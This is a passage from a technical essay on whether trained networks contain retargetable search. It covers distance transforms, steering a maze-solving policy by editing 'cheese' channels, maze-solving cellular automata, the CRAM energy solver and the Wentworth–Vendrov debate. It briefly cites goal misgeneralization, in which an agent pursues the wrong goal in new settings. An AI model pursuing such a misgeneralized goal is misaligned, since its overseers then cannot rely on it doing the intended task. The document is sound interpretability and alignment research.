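The forum summary's author replied that it made sense to define an optimizer as a retargetable search process, but asked where the boundary lies. Suppose a circuit in a transformer could switch, depending on the prompt, between gradient descent on the sum of absolute errors, the sum of squared errors and the largest single error. These are different objectives. For the data 0, 0 and 6, the single numbers that fit best are 0, 2 and 3 respectively. Would this switching be enough? What if only changing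 a parameter inside the network could make the switch? And how much of a circuit can change before it is a new circuit rather than the old one with a new target? The author tentatively answered that there may be no clear cutoff, as with "agent" and other terms in the field.

The distance transform uses one mechanism for all its goals. Enlarging the map from 12 cells to 120 adds 108 single-cell goals and no new rules. Switching from one single-cell goal to another changes two starting labels and leaves the update and the read-out the same. Counting objectives seems the wrong way to decide whether a system is retargetable, because three separate circuits and a selector would pass a test with three objectives, yet would need a fourth circuit for a fourth objective.

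Still, nostalgebraist's objection has some force here. The distance transform always minimizes the number of steps to a marked set, just as the transformer layer always reduces squared error on whatever examples it receives. If the marked cell is merely data, neither objective ever changes. One way to separate the two cases is to hold the facts of the problem fixed and check whether an input can still change which outcome is best. In the ring, the preferred destination can move while the walls and the agent stay where they are. In the layer, once the examples are fixed, no remaining input can replace squared error with another measure. An input can therefore retarget the distance transform to a different destination, but not to a different measure of a good route.

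The dispute doesn't depend on how language models learn from examples, which is unsettled. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that the experiments behind the gradient descent claim used models trained explicitly for in-context learning, whereas ordinary language models develop the ability through general training.

### A movable goal inside a trained network

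Researchers have measured how small a change can redirect a trained network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Langosco and colleagues trained by reward to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and its input is a picture of the maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top right corner.

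The researchers looked at the network's activations, the numbers it computes for a given picture, about halfway through the network, where there are 32,768 of them in 128 channels of 16 by 16. By eye, they picked out eleven channels with positive activations at the location of the cheese. To test whether these channels carry the location, they replaced their activations with those from a different maze. The most probable move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

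So the channels mostly carry the location of the cheese, but they also carry other information. A second test, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, gave a weaker result. Activations from a random maze changed the move probabilities by 1.26%, compared with 0.88% for activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is smaller than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese's location.

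They then set a single activation in channel 55, one of the eleven, to +5.5. In many mazes the mouse ignored the real cheese and went towards the place corresponding to the edited activation. To measure the effect across whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn and computed the probability of each correct move on the direct path there. The geometric mean of these probabilities averaged 0.647 over the squares of 13-by-13 mazes when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven.

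These figures are not success rates. If every move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the route without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time, though it might still arrive after a wrong move. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

The failures depend on where the target is. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the forum post that preceded the paper, reports that the edit works reliably for targets in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere. In the paper, control weakens as the target gets farther from the path between the mouse's starting point and the top right corner. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually headed for the top right instead.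 The distance transform works equally well for every goal, including each of the twelve cells in the ring.

This is good evidence that a trained network can have a goal representation that people can move, but it isn't evidence of a distance transform. The eleven channels mark where the cheese is but don't label the other cells with their distances from it, and the paper reports no wavefront spreading from the mark. The mouse's choices at forks also depend on the straight-line distance to the cheese, even after the researchers account for the number of steps, which is all a distance transform uses. This last piece of evidence is modest, because the two distances are strongly correlated (0.886) and removing straight-line distance from the statistical model lowers its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%.

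It's also unclear whether the edit changes the network's goal or only where the network registers cheese. Mini and colleagues computed the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracted it as the mouse moved. In most of their examples, this had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the difference might have been expected to make the mouse seek cheese more strongly, but it didn't change the mouse's choices. The edit may therefore work like moving the cheese in the input image, leaving the goal of reaching cheese unchanged. This distinction doesn't arise for the distance transform, because its goal is just the mark on the map.

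Later work on the same network studied channels in the last convolutional layer, closer to the output, whose total activation seems to mean "go up" or "go right". When the total for channel 121 is high and the cheese is in its training area, the way to the cheese is almost always up. With the cheese elsewhere, a high total still sends the mouse up about 95% of the time, usually away from the cheese. Setting this channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese at the bottom right raised the share in which the mouse found it from 40% to 52%. Channels like these could also get their direction from a distance field, so they don't rule one out. But a field with the cheese as its only source would not keep pointing to the corner. At least part of the old destination is in the weights, so changing the goal input can't remove it.

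The neat cheese channels may be specific to this network. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* found no channels specialized for particular targets in a different agent, which collects several kinds of object. In that agent, regions of strongly negative activation mark the objects of interest and become more positive as the agent collects them. Adding the same number to every activation in a channel could still redirect the agent completely, so a goal can be changed without a separate channel for each target.

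Reading a location out of a network is much easier than showing how the network uses it. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) trained a different network on the same maze task and fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. The probes detected cheese at one particular position with about 99% accuracy. But the comparison mazes had no cheese, so a probe that detected cheese anywhere would have scored just as well. NicholasKees and janus warn more generally that a probe can find information the network doesn't use. Mini and colleagues avoid this problem by editing the activations and observing what the mouse does.

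### Switching between stored goals

An animal could also change goals without computing a new field. In endotaxis, a proposed model of animal navigation, the brain produces a "virtual odor" for each important place, and the animal follows it as it would a real smell. One group of neurons, the map cells, learns which places are connected. When the animal walks between two neighbouring places, the connection between their map cells strengthens. Afterwards, wherever the animal stands, activity in the map cells is highest for its current place and falls off along the paths leading away from it.

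When the animal finds water, a goal cell for water stores the pattern of activity at that place. Afterward, the cell's signal measures how much the current pattern overlaps with the stored one. Under suitable conditions, the signal drops by a roughly constant factor with each step of distance from the water, so the animal can take the shortest route by always moving to where the signal is stronger. In effect the signal is a distance field, though the animal reads it only at its own location and adjacent ones.

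To go to the exit instead of the water, the animal sends a different goal cell's signal to the part of the brain that follows smells, without a new wave having to spread from the exit. For all twelve single-cell goals in the ring, the model would need twelve goal cells with twelve connections each, or 144 stored numbers, plus the connections of the map. The distance transform stores no fields and computes twelve new labels for each goal. It can also accept a cell that no agent has visited as a goal, whereas the animal has to find a resource before it can store its location.

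This resembles the imagined circuit that switches among three objectives, but the goal cells all use the same map cells instead of acting as three separate planners. In a simulation on a ring of 14 places, the researchers added a shortcut. As soon as the simulated animal had walked it once, the goal signal changed to include it, and one route shrank from five steps to three without the animal having to relearn the goal. A set of fixed routes, one per goal, could not have adjusted like this.

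The model also shares the distance transform's limitation of leading to only one of several goals. If water appears in a second place, the signal for water develops two peaks, and the animal goes to a nearby one. The model has a shorter range than the distance transform because its signal shrinks by a constant factor with each step and soon disappears in the noise of real neurons. With noise at 1% of the maximum signal, simulated animals navigated perfectly over about nine steps, while a distance transform's labels for neighboring positions on the way to the goal differ by 1 however far away it is.

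For patrolling, the model changes the goal as the animal moves. A place's "neglect" grows with the time since the last visit and falls when the animal returns, and the animal heads for neglected places. A simulated animal with low noise visited all 127 places in a branching maze in 252 steps, the fewest possible. It had to leave the same junctions in different directions on different visits, which no fixed field over those places would allow.

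## The map and the move rule: where the computation still works

A distance transform with a fixed update and a fixed move rule works for any arrangement of walls, and for a map of any size if it runs long enough. It can fail when the world has features that its move rule leaves out, such as one-way doors, pushable boxes, or steps with uncertain results.

New walls are the easiest change. Put the goal of the twelve-cell ring back at row 1, column 4, and suppose someone walls up row 2, column 5:

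```
before         after
3 2 1 0 1      3 2 1 0 1
4 # # # 2      4 # # # #
5 6 5 4 3      5 6 7 8 9
```

An agent at row 3, column 3 used to go right and arrive in five steps. Now the cell on its left holds a 6 and the cell on its right holds an 8, so it goes left and arrives in seven. Computing the field takes nine sweeps instead of six, but the rule is the same.

The program does have to start again from infinity. The rule never raises a label, so if the program continued sweeping from the old field, row 3, column 5 would keep its label of 3 even though it is now a dead end. The agent would walk there and then move back and forth between columns 4 and 5. Opening a wall can only shorten distances, so in that case the program can continue from the old field.

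### Larger maps need more steps

A ring nine columns wide has 20 cells, the farthest of which is ten steps from the goal. Six sweeps finish the small ring but leave seven cells of the wide one at infinity. A program that runs until nothing changes will run the extra sweeps, but a value iteration network won't, because its number of repetitions is fixed.

Trained networks can also use one local rule on much larger maps. A neural cellular automaton is a network in which every cell of a grid repeatedly applies the same small learned rule to its own state and its neighbours' states. Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, ran one with about 10,000 parameters on mazes of increasing size without changing any weights. It solved 100% of the test mazes at each size, but the larger ones took many more steps:

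| Maze size | Steps allowed | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 | 300 | 100% |
| 59 × 59 | 2,000 | 100% |
| 201 × 201 | 13,000 | 100% |

From the smallest maze to the largest, the side length grows about 15-fold and the number of steps 43-fold. This is unsurprising, since a winding route can grow faster than the side of the maze. DeepThink, an older recurrent network with 784,000 parameters, solved 74% of the largest mazes, but it ran for only 2,000 steps, so we can't tell whether its rule failed or it needed more time.

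*2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) trained a cellular automaton on one set of 30-by-30 mazes and tested it on 1,000 mazes from a different generator, whose mazes had a different wall density and different corridor shapes. Without further training, the automaton found a valid path in every maze and a shortest path in 99.4% of them.

### New kinds of move

Suppose that a door in the original ring, between columns 3 and 4 of row 3, lets agents through only from right to left. An agent at row 3, column 3 can no longer go right, so its distance to the goal rises from 5 to 7. The update gives the correct 7 if the set of reachable neighbours $N(s)$ leaves out the cell behind the door. If $N(s)$ still includes every adjacent open cell, the update gives 5, and the agent walks into the door forever.

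Labels have to spread backwards through one-way doors, too. A wavefront that starts at the goal and passes through doors in the direction an agent walks would also reach row 3, column 3 after five steps, but that is the distance from the goal to the cell, and the agent needs the distance from the cell to the goal.

If a program takes a list of permitted moves for each cell as input, adding a door only requires changing the list. If the program's code connects every pair of adjacent open cells, someone has to rewrite the code to add a door.

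Boxes are harder to handle because they change the map as the agent moves. Suppose the ring has no door and has a box at row 3, column 4, which the agent can push but not pull. The ordinary field sends an agent at row 3, column 3 to the right. Its first step pushes the box into the corner, where the box blocks the way. The agent then has to turn around and walk eight more steps, for a total of nine. Going left at the start would have taken seven.

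Treating the box as a wall solves this case, but it fails when the agent has to push a box to get through. The general solution, as for the goal of visiting two cells, is a larger map with one node for each combination of agent position and box position. The ring then has 12 × 11 = 132 nodes, connected by walking and pushing moves, and the usual rule labels them correctly. An open ten-by-ten room has about 376 million nodes with four identical boxes and about 17 trillion with eight.

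Chance can require a different update. Suppose there is no box, but a step right from row 3, column 4 succeeds only a quarter of the time, and otherwise a trapdoor drops the agent at row 3, column 2. The expected number of steps from row 3, column 4 is then

$$1+\tfrac14\cdot 3+\tfrac34\cdot 6=6.25.$$

An agent at row 3, column 3 should now go left, because that takes 7 steps and going right takes 7.25 on average. The distance transform still labels row 3, column 4 with a 4, the length of the route when the step succeeds, so the agent goes right. Changing $N(s)$ can't fix this, because the rule takes a minimum over next cells as if the agent could choose among them. Value iteration averages over the possible results of each action before it chooses the best one.

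### The lookup-table objection

A commenter objected that Wentworth's definition of search would include lookup tables and apparently every other way of solving problems. Wentworth replied that the definition excludes methods specific to a small number of problems.

A table is a reasonable way to store plans for a single map. The ring has 12 possible starts and 12 possible goals, so 144 entries are enough to give the next step for every pair.

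The table grows quickly once the walls can change. Each of the 15 cells in a 3-by-5 grid can be wall or open floor, which gives $2^{15}=32{,}768$ layouts. A layout with $k$ open cells needs $k^2$ entries, so a table for all of them needs

$$\sum_{k=0}^{15}\binom{15}{k}k^2=15\cdot16\cdot2^{13}=1{,}966{,}080$$

entries. If the goal can be any set of cells, the total is about 143 million. Even with single goals, adding a sixth column raises it from 2 million to 22 million. The distance transform covers all these cases with the same one-line rule.

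In his reply, Wentworth doesn't say how many problems count as a small number, and a table with two million entries solves a lot of problems. A clearer difference is that the distance transform works out its answer after it receives the map, while something else had to work out every entry in the table. The table also has no answer for a map it doesn't include.

This suggests testing a trained network on maps that were not in its training data, which it should solve if it has learned a general method but not if it has memorized its training mazes. But a method can solve millions of new mazes and still depend on something they all have in common.

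### Dead-end filling

Dead-end filling is one such method. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) defines a dead end as a cell with only one passage to the rest of the maze. Removing a dead end leaves the solution intact and can turn the next cell into a new dead end. The method keeps removing dead ends other than the start and goal until none are left.

If the agent starts at row 3, column 3 in the ring with row 2, column 5 walled up, the cells at row 1, column 5 and row 3, column 5 are dead ends. Removing row 3, column 5 makes row 3, column 4 a dead end, so that cell is removed too. The eight remaining cells are the route to the goal.

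Dead-end filling only counts each cell's open neighbours, so it removes nothing from the original ring, where every cell has two. It returns all twelve cells, which show two routes to the goal but not which is shorter. The distance transform chooses the shorter one because its labels record how far the goal is in each direction.

In a maze without loops, there is exactly one route between any two cells, and dead-end filling always finds it. If the goal moves, the same rule finds the new route. The method is retargetable and works on any such maze, yet it never computes a distance or compares two routes. So showing that a network is retargetable and solves new mazes is not enough to show that it runs a distance transform.

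### Testing two maze networks

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested what two networks from earlier research had learned. DT-Net is a recurrent network of the DeepThink design, which receives the maze image again at each iteration. PI-Net is an implicit network. It uses a solver to find a state that its layers leave unchanged, and computes its output from that state. Each network has about 780,000 parameters and returns an image of the route.

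Both had learned from the same 50,000 small mazes, 9 by 9 pixels each. None of the mazes had loops, and the start was always at a dead end. Earlier tests had changed only the size of the maze. Knutson and colleagues also tested mazes with loops and starts that were not at dead ends, and they counted an answer as correct only if it was a shortest valid path.

The researchers tested both networks on 100 mazes at each size from 9 by 9 to 99 by 99. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every maze. PI-Net did nearly as well on the smaller mazes but got worse above 59 by 59. Its results depended heavily on a memory setting in the solver. With the setting at 40, apparently the original value, PI-Net failed on every 49-by-49 maze, so the researchers raised it to 1,000.

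When the start cell could have more than one open neighbour, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. The more open neighbours the start cell had, the more often the networks failed. Many errors were at or right beside the start cell. Larger mazes didn't make this much worse.

Loops were added to the mazes by turning each wall between neighbouring cells into a passage with a probability $p$, called percolation. DT-Net's accuracy dropped rapidly as $p$ rose above 0, and PI-Net's did almost the same. Running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations didn't help. More sweeps improve a distance transform that has run for too few, so these failures suggest a problem with the method rather than the running time.

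When a maze had loops, DT-Net wrongly left them in its picture of the route, just as dead-end filling does. Knutson and colleagues therefore ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation values, and DT-Net gave the same output 98.8% of the time. The shared errors are better evidence of DT-Net's method than the shared correct answers, because every correct method returns the same path in a maze without loops.

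Still, DT-Net doesn't run exactly this algorithm. Dead-end filling works wherever the start is, while DT-Net fails on 28% of small mazes when the start isn't restricted to dead ends. The comparison also covers only outputs. Matching the network's intermediate states to the algorithm's steps would give stronger evidence, and Knutson and colleagues cite earlier research that found some evidence of such a match. PI-Net's answers often resembled those of dead-end filling but were missing pieces of the path, so exact agreement was low.

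Dead-end filling might also explain the cellular automaton's success on 201 by 201 mazes. Etcheverry and colleagues describe its cells as exploring many paths in parallel, after which waves travel back along the dead ends and erase them. This looks more like dead-end filling than reading a route from a finished distance field, although they also compare the exploration to breadth-first search.

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures on loops may be goal misgeneralization, in which a system pursues the wrong goal in new surroundings, like the agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors. The comparison is loose because that agent still reaches a destination, whereas an agent can't work out which way to go from a picture with a loop in it. It seems simpler to say that DT-Net learned a method that was correct for every maze it had seen.

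Training on mazes with loops fixed part of the problem. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9-by-9 mazes, each with one of six percolation values from 0 to 0.99. Raising the value from 0 to 0.01 greatly improved DT-Net's accuracy across the test mazes. But the networks trained on more loops were worse at solving mazes larger than 9-by-9, and their answers no longer matched any algorithm the researchers could identify. One network with a different design, trained without loops, sometimes returned a valid path that was too long, such as 11 steps where 8 were enough.

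A network can give the right answer even if its internal state never settles. After 3,000 iterations, the original DT-Net's state usually alternated between two points. It did so in 98 of 100 mazes at 49 by 49, all of which it solved. A distance transform can stop when its state stops changing, but a program using that rule would never have stopped here. PI-Net's state settled every time, but its answers on large mazes were sometimes wrong.

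### A solver with 18 parameters, then 29

*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000 × Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026), a preprint from the London company Prefrontal, describes a much smaller example, in which we can see exactly what is missing when loops appear. The system, called CRAM, solves puzzles by lowering an energy, a number that depends on the current guess at the answer.

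For mazes, the guess marks every cell as on (part of the route) or off. If $x_i$ is the mark on cell $i$, the energy of a guess is

$$E(x)=\tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j}K_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\sum_i B(x_i).$$

$K_{ij}$ is the penalty for a pair of marks on cells $i$ and $j$, and it is zero unless $j$ lies in the 3-by-3 window centred on $i$. $B$ is the penalty for a single mark. The penalties are the same everywhere in the maze, so there are only 18 numbers to learn. Walls stay off, and the start and goal stay on.

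Hoover and colleagues trained these 18 numbers on 1,000 solved mazes from Maze-Unique, a benchmark of 30-by-30 mazes with one route each. Training took 0.13 seconds. To solve a new maze, the program switches every open cell on, then repeatedly picks a random cell whose energy would fall if it were switched, and switches it. It stops when no such cell is left. Every switch turns off one dead-end cell, so the program carries out dead-end filling. It solved all 1,000 test mazes after each of three training runs.

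CRAM lowers an explicit numerical objective, its energy, step by step, which makes it look like a clear case of an optimizer, but that objective does not fully specify the task. The starting position supplies the rest. On every maze that Hoover and colleagues used for development, a board with all the free cells off had lower energy than the solution, so a solver that found the true minimum would erase the route. CRAM gets the right answer only because it starts with everything on and stops at the first guess that no single change improves.

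The same 18-parameter design solved none of the mazes in Maze-Hard, the benchmark on which He and Wu ran their wave. These mazes have loops, and choosing between the two sides of a loop requires distances to the goal, which the energy cannot store.

Hoover and colleagues then added a hidden number $z_i$ to each open cell. All of these numbers start at 0 and change together:

$$z_i\leftarrow\frac1m\Bigl(\sum_{j\in N(i)}z_j+g_i\Bigr),\qquad g_i=\begin{cases}1&\text{at the goal}\\0&\text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

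$N(i)$ contains the open cells beside cell $i$, and $m$ is a learned number greater than 4. Only the goal gets a positive value on the first update. A cell at distance $d$ from the goal gets its first positive value on update $d+1$, so a wavefront spreads from the goal as it does in a distance transform. Since a cell has at most four neighbours, each update multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $4/m$, so the field converges from any starting values.

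In the ring, with $m=5$ chosen for illustration, the cell to the right of row 3, column 3 has 11.5 times the value of the cell to the left, so an agent that moves towards the higher value correctly goes right. However, the field is not an exact distance transform, because each cell adds up its neighbours' values instead of taking the best one. Many long routes through an open area can therefore outweigh a single shorter route along a corridor.

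After the field settles in CRAM, each cell gives the most weight to one neighboring cell, usually the one with the highest value. These links form a tree that leads to the goal, because they connect only one way around each loop. CRAM then switches on all open cells and prunes dead ends as before, rather than moving an agent along the field. In the ring, the links leave a gap in the circle near row 3, column 2, so dead-end filling can remove the six cells on the longer side and leave the route to the right.

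The field and its links add 11 parameters, for a total of 29. One is $m$, five set the strength of the links, and five set a preference among directions. This version solved 999 of the 1,000 test mazes in each of three runs, after about half a minute of training. All three runs failed on the same maze, where a six-cell dead end beside the route stayed on.

The best earlier result in their comparison is 89.2%, from the cellular automaton of Etcheverry and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because an answer counts as correct only if it matches the one path stored in the benchmark. Every maze that Hoover and colleagues checked for multiple shortest paths has at least 512 of them. The stored path depends on the order in which the search program tries the directions, and CRAM's five direction parameters can learn this preference. When Etcheverry and colleagues used breadth-first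 search paths instead of A\* paths as the correct answers, their score rose from 89.2% to 96.2%.

Hoover and colleagues also supplied the most important part of the solution themselves. They decided that a field should spread from the goal and that links should follow it, and training only adjusted the numbers. When they let training set the field's input from each type of cell, instead of fixing the input at the goal, the system solved none of 300 development mazes. They call learning such hidden quantities in general, without knowing the task in advance, an open problem.

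With three distinct values set by hand, CRAM solves every Maze-Unique test maze, so a high score there shows only that a model has learned a few rules about pairs of cells. The paper concludes that success on such puzzles doesn't show that a model can handle harder tasks. Its experiments support this well, since 18 numbers gave a perfect score on one maze benchmark and zero on another.

### How broad is a broad class?

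Wentworth's "fairly broad range" of problems could mean every map of one kind, or it could mean many different kinds of problem.

The distance transform easily meets the narrower requirement. It handles an unlimited number of problems, covering every finite grid, every arrangement of walls and every set of goal cells. Dead-end filling also handles an unlimited number, but only in mazes without loops, so the class of problems has to include the variations an agent is likely to encounter as well as being large.

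If the range has to include different kinds of problem, a program that accepts only grids of walls and floor doesn't qualify, because it can't plan a delivery schedule or solve a sliding-tile puzzle. Wentworth's examples suggest that he means a range this wide. He says that the useful tricks in search, such as estimating the remaining distance to guide A\*, work for a very wide variety of problems.

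A defender of the distance transform can reply that the rule works on any graph, not only a grid. It needs only a set of nodes, the moves between them and a set of goal nodes. In a sliding-tile puzzle, each arrangement of the tiles is a node and each slide is a move. Starting from the solved arrangement, the same rule labels every other arrangement with the number of slides needed to solve it. The ring with boxes and the copies of the ring that record which goals an agent has visited can also be written as graphs, so they can serve as maps too.

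The reply is correct, but the graph may be far too large to label. The eight-tile puzzle has 181,440 arrangements that can reach the solved one, and a computer can easily label them all. With 15 tiles there are about 10 trillion, and with 24 about $8\times10^{24}$. The distance transform labels every one. A\* can instead work from a short procedure that lists the moves from any arrangement, and it generates only the arrangements it visits. It can still take exponentially long on a hard problem, so the amount of computation alone doesn't disqualify the distance transform.

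The stronger objection is that someone has to construct the graph, which can be most of the work. In Sudoku, a player fills a 9-by-9 board with digits so that none repeats in a row, column or 3-by-3 box. The nodes could be partly filled boards, and each move could add a digit. If a board with 50 empty cells can still be completed, its distance to a solution is 50, which we could find by counting the cells. The hard part is finding which full boards are valid solutions so that the program can mark them as goals, and this solves the puzzle before the distance transform runs.

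A program that turns new problems into graphs and a distance transform that labels the graphs could together form a general-purpose search. The distance transform alone is general over the graphs it receives, and its share of the planning depends on how much work went into making them.

In each of the trained networks tested in this section, the designers supplied the graph. They arranged the computation as a grid in which information passes between nearby cells, so the network never had to discover which places are next to each other. Its success on new mazes shows that it can apply a method to new layouts of that grid. Showing that it can build the graph for an unfamiliar kind of problem would take a different experiment, in which the input is a description of new moves that the designers have not built into the network.

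## The update step: is anything being evaluated?

A shortest route between opposite corners of an open ten-by-ten grid takes nine steps across and nine steps down in some order, so there are $\binom{18}{9}=48{,}620$ of them. With detours included, about $4\times10^{19}$ routes connect the corners without visiting a cell twice. The distance transform works with links between neighbouring cells instead of listing routes, and the grid has only 360 links (180 neighbouring pairs, each in two directions). Breadth-first search reads every link once, while the version with sweeps reads every link on each of 18 sweeps, for a total of 6,480 reads. Both label the far corner 18, the length of a shortest route.

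Whether the distance transform evaluates options depends on what counts as an option. An option could be a whole plan (a complete route from the agent to the goal), a partial plan (such as the last six steps of a route), or a single move.

### How a minimum over links replaces a list of routes

The distance transform can ignore whole routes because of Bellman's principle, which states that the remainder of a shortest route, from any cell along it, is itself a shortest route. Let $D(s)$ be the true length of the shortest route from cell $s$ to the goal. For every cell that can reach the goal, other than the goal itself,

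$$D(s)=1+\min_{s'\in N(s)}D(s').$$

To prove this, take a shortest route from $s$. Its first step leads to some neighbour $s'$, and the rest is a route of length $D(s)-1$ from there. So $D(s')\le D(s)-1$, and the right-hand side is at most $D(s)$. Conversely, adding a step from $s$ to the front of a shortest route from the best neighbour gives a route from $s$, so $D(s)$ is at most the right-hand side. The two sides are therefore equal.

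The proof that the sweeps reach these values is an induction like the one for He and Wu's wave. After $n$ sweeps, every cell within $n$ steps of the goal has its true distance and every other cell is still at infinity, so the next sweep labels exactly the cells at distance $n+1$.

The program saves computation because $\min(1+a,\,1+b)=1+\min(a,b)$. If one route from a cell is longer than another, it is still longer after we add the same steps in front of both, so the program can keep the smaller number and discard the rest. This only works if the number of steps needed to finish from a cell doesn't depend on how the agent got there, which is why "visit both goals" needed extra copies of the map. *Dark control*, a paper that models a brain network as a reinforcement learning agent, describes the same advantage in Bellman's equation, which defines the optimal values "without querying the entire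 space of policies".

A program can count the 48,620 shortest routes without listing them. It gives the goal a count of 1 and every other cell the sum of the counts of its neighbours that are one step closer to the goal. Along the diagonal the counts are 2, 6, 20, 70, up to 48,620 at the far corner. That total includes every shortest route exactly once, but the program computes it only by adding pairs of numbers.

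### What the minimum compares

A neighbour's label, if finite, is the length of an actual route from that neighbour to the goal. Adding 1 gives the length of a route from the cell being updated, and taking the minimum selects the shortest of up to four such routes. For an agent elsewhere on the map, these routes are partial plans, because they cover only the end of its journey. So we could say that the update scores partial plans by their length.

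When all cells update at once, though, taking the minimum involves almost no choice. A cell gets its first finite label from neighbours that the wavefront reached on the previous sweep. These all have the same label, and the cell's other neighbours are still at infinity. Later sweeps compare different finite labels but never change the cell's own label. He and Wu's wave doesn't use a minimum at all. A silent unit becomes active if any neighbour was active one step earlier. The shortest route is selected because the wave arrives along it first, and a trained Sokoban network also favours the first path to connect.

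Taking the minimum matters more when a program overwrites labels as it goes. When the label at row 3, column 1 of the ring changed from 7 to 5, the program compared the stored length of one route with the length of a shorter one and kept the shorter. Both versions produce the same finished field, so we can't tell from the field whether any such comparison took place.

Value iteration that starts from 0 everywhere compares the first steps of paths that haven't reached the goal. After three sweeps, a value of −3 is the total reward for three such steps. A distance transform that starts from infinity compares only the last steps of paths, which end at the goal.

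The read-out is a clearer case of evaluation. At row 3, column 3 of the ring, the agent compares a 6 with a 4 and steps to the 4. This is option evaluation in the ordinary sense, because the program scores each candidate action by where it leads and picks the best. It compares at most four moves, but each score reflects the whole remaining path to the goal.

A programmer can remove this comparison too. When the wavefront first reaches a cell, the program can store an arrow pointing back to the neighbour it came from, and the agent can follow the arrows without reading any labels. The route is still a shortest one. With synchronous sweeps and arrows, the computation never chooses between a better and a worse known option.

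So a distance transform evaluates single moves if the agent uses the usual read-out, but it does not evaluate whole plans. Whether it evaluates partial plans depends on the order in which the program updates the cells.

### Does search mean enumerating candidates?

In August 2022, Ivan Vendrov and John Wentworth disagreed about how much enumeration the word "search" implies. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, responded to the argument that training favours search because a search program is short. He objected that short programs can be very slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order, is probably the shortest sorting program and is useless in practice. Gradient descent adjusts a network with fixed computation and memory, so whatever a search uses is unavailable for a better direct policy.

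He made an exception that applies to the networks in this field. Randomized mazes have few regularities to exploit, so search needs few resources compared with the alternatives, and a network might well learn it. But this leaves open whether such a network would learn to list routes or to spread distances, which require very different amounts of resources.

In the comments, Vendrov described search as a continuum. A program is more search-like if it enumerates possible actions and evaluates their consequences, and less search-like if it maps its inputs directly to actions. Depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up to try another, is at one end, and a thermostat is at the other.

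Wentworth replied that this was definitely not what he meant. He called enumeration "brute force search" and thought it a wildly inefficient way to do general search. His example was gradient descent, where almost none of the algorithmic work comes from evaluating consequences directly. If a function has a million inputs, estimating its gradient by testing a small change to each input would take about a million evaluations. Backpropagation, the method used to compute gradients in neural networks, finds the whole gradient with roughly as much computation as a few evaluations. This fits his later definition of general-purpose search, which uses evaluation only to test the finished plan.

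Vendrov agreed that gradient descent and A\* are central examples of search, but for the opposite reason. He said they evaluate the objective on millions of candidates in realistic problems. People solving a hard problem may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, so he called their reasoning "not very search-like".

Wentworth and Vendrov were partly counting different things. A\* examines many partial routes and few complete ones. Wentworth is right that it doesn't generate and grade whole routes, and Vendrov is also right that it scores many candidates, if partial routes count as candidates.

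If they do count, Vendrov's example of A\* supports counting the distance transform as search. When A\*'s estimate of the remaining distance is set to zero and every step has the same cost, it visits cells in order of distance, as breadth-first search does. If it starts at the goal and runs until no cells are left, it computes the distance transform. It would be odd to call A\* a central example of search but exclude the same algorithm for lacking a heuristic.

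### Optimization without candidates

Vendrov's example of the opposite extreme from brute force was Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations. The method subtracts multiples of one equation from the others until each equation contains a single unknown. It can solve optimization problems such as minimizing a bowl-shaped quadratic function, because the function's slopes are all zero at its lowest point, and setting them to zero gives linear equations. To minimize $(x-3)^2+5$, for example, we set the slope $2(x-3)$ to zero and get $x=3$, without trying other values such as $x=2$ or $x=4$.

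Vendrov thought it strange to call this a search algorithm, since it computes the best answer without evaluating any possibilities, but he noted that Wentworth's definition would include it. Wentworth acknowledged that he treats "search" and a narrow sense of "optimization" as near synonyms, because both take in an objective and return something that scores well on it. Vendrov considers search only one kind of optimization.

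A commenter on *Selection vs Control* had raised a similar case, a program that differentiates a convex function and solves algebraically for the point where the gradient is zero. The commenter called it an internal optimizer that isn't iterative, and used it to object to Flint's definition, which requires a system to move towards its target from some starting point.

Vendrov adopted Abram Demski's term "selection" to avoid further confusion and added a note to his post. He had used "search" to mean a process that evaluates multiple candidates before returning the best one, and he considered it more search-like the more candidates it evaluates.

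In *Selection vs Control*, Demski describes a typical selection process as one that constructs an element of the search space, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again. Trying one element does not change the quality of another, and only the final output matters. A controller, such as a guided missile, can carry out only one course of action, and every decision along the way counts. An agent in a maze is a controller in this sense, but it may have a selection process inside, as a chess program does when it considers many moves before playing one.

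A distance transform seems to fail Demski's description because it doesn't construct whole routes, but it is close to game-tree search, which Demski puts "solidly" on the selection side. In game-tree search, a program can't measure the quality of a move directly, so it searches for good moves in the positions that follow.

The resemblance is easier to see in a recursive program. To find the distance from one corner of the ten-by-ten grid, the program finds the distances from the cell on the right and the cell below, takes the smaller and adds 1 (moves right and down are enough on an open grid). It finds those two distances the same way, until it reaches the goal. Without storing any answers, it runs the procedure 184,755 times, and 48,620 of these runs end at the goal, one for each shortest route. Storing each cell's answer reduces the work to 100 calculations.

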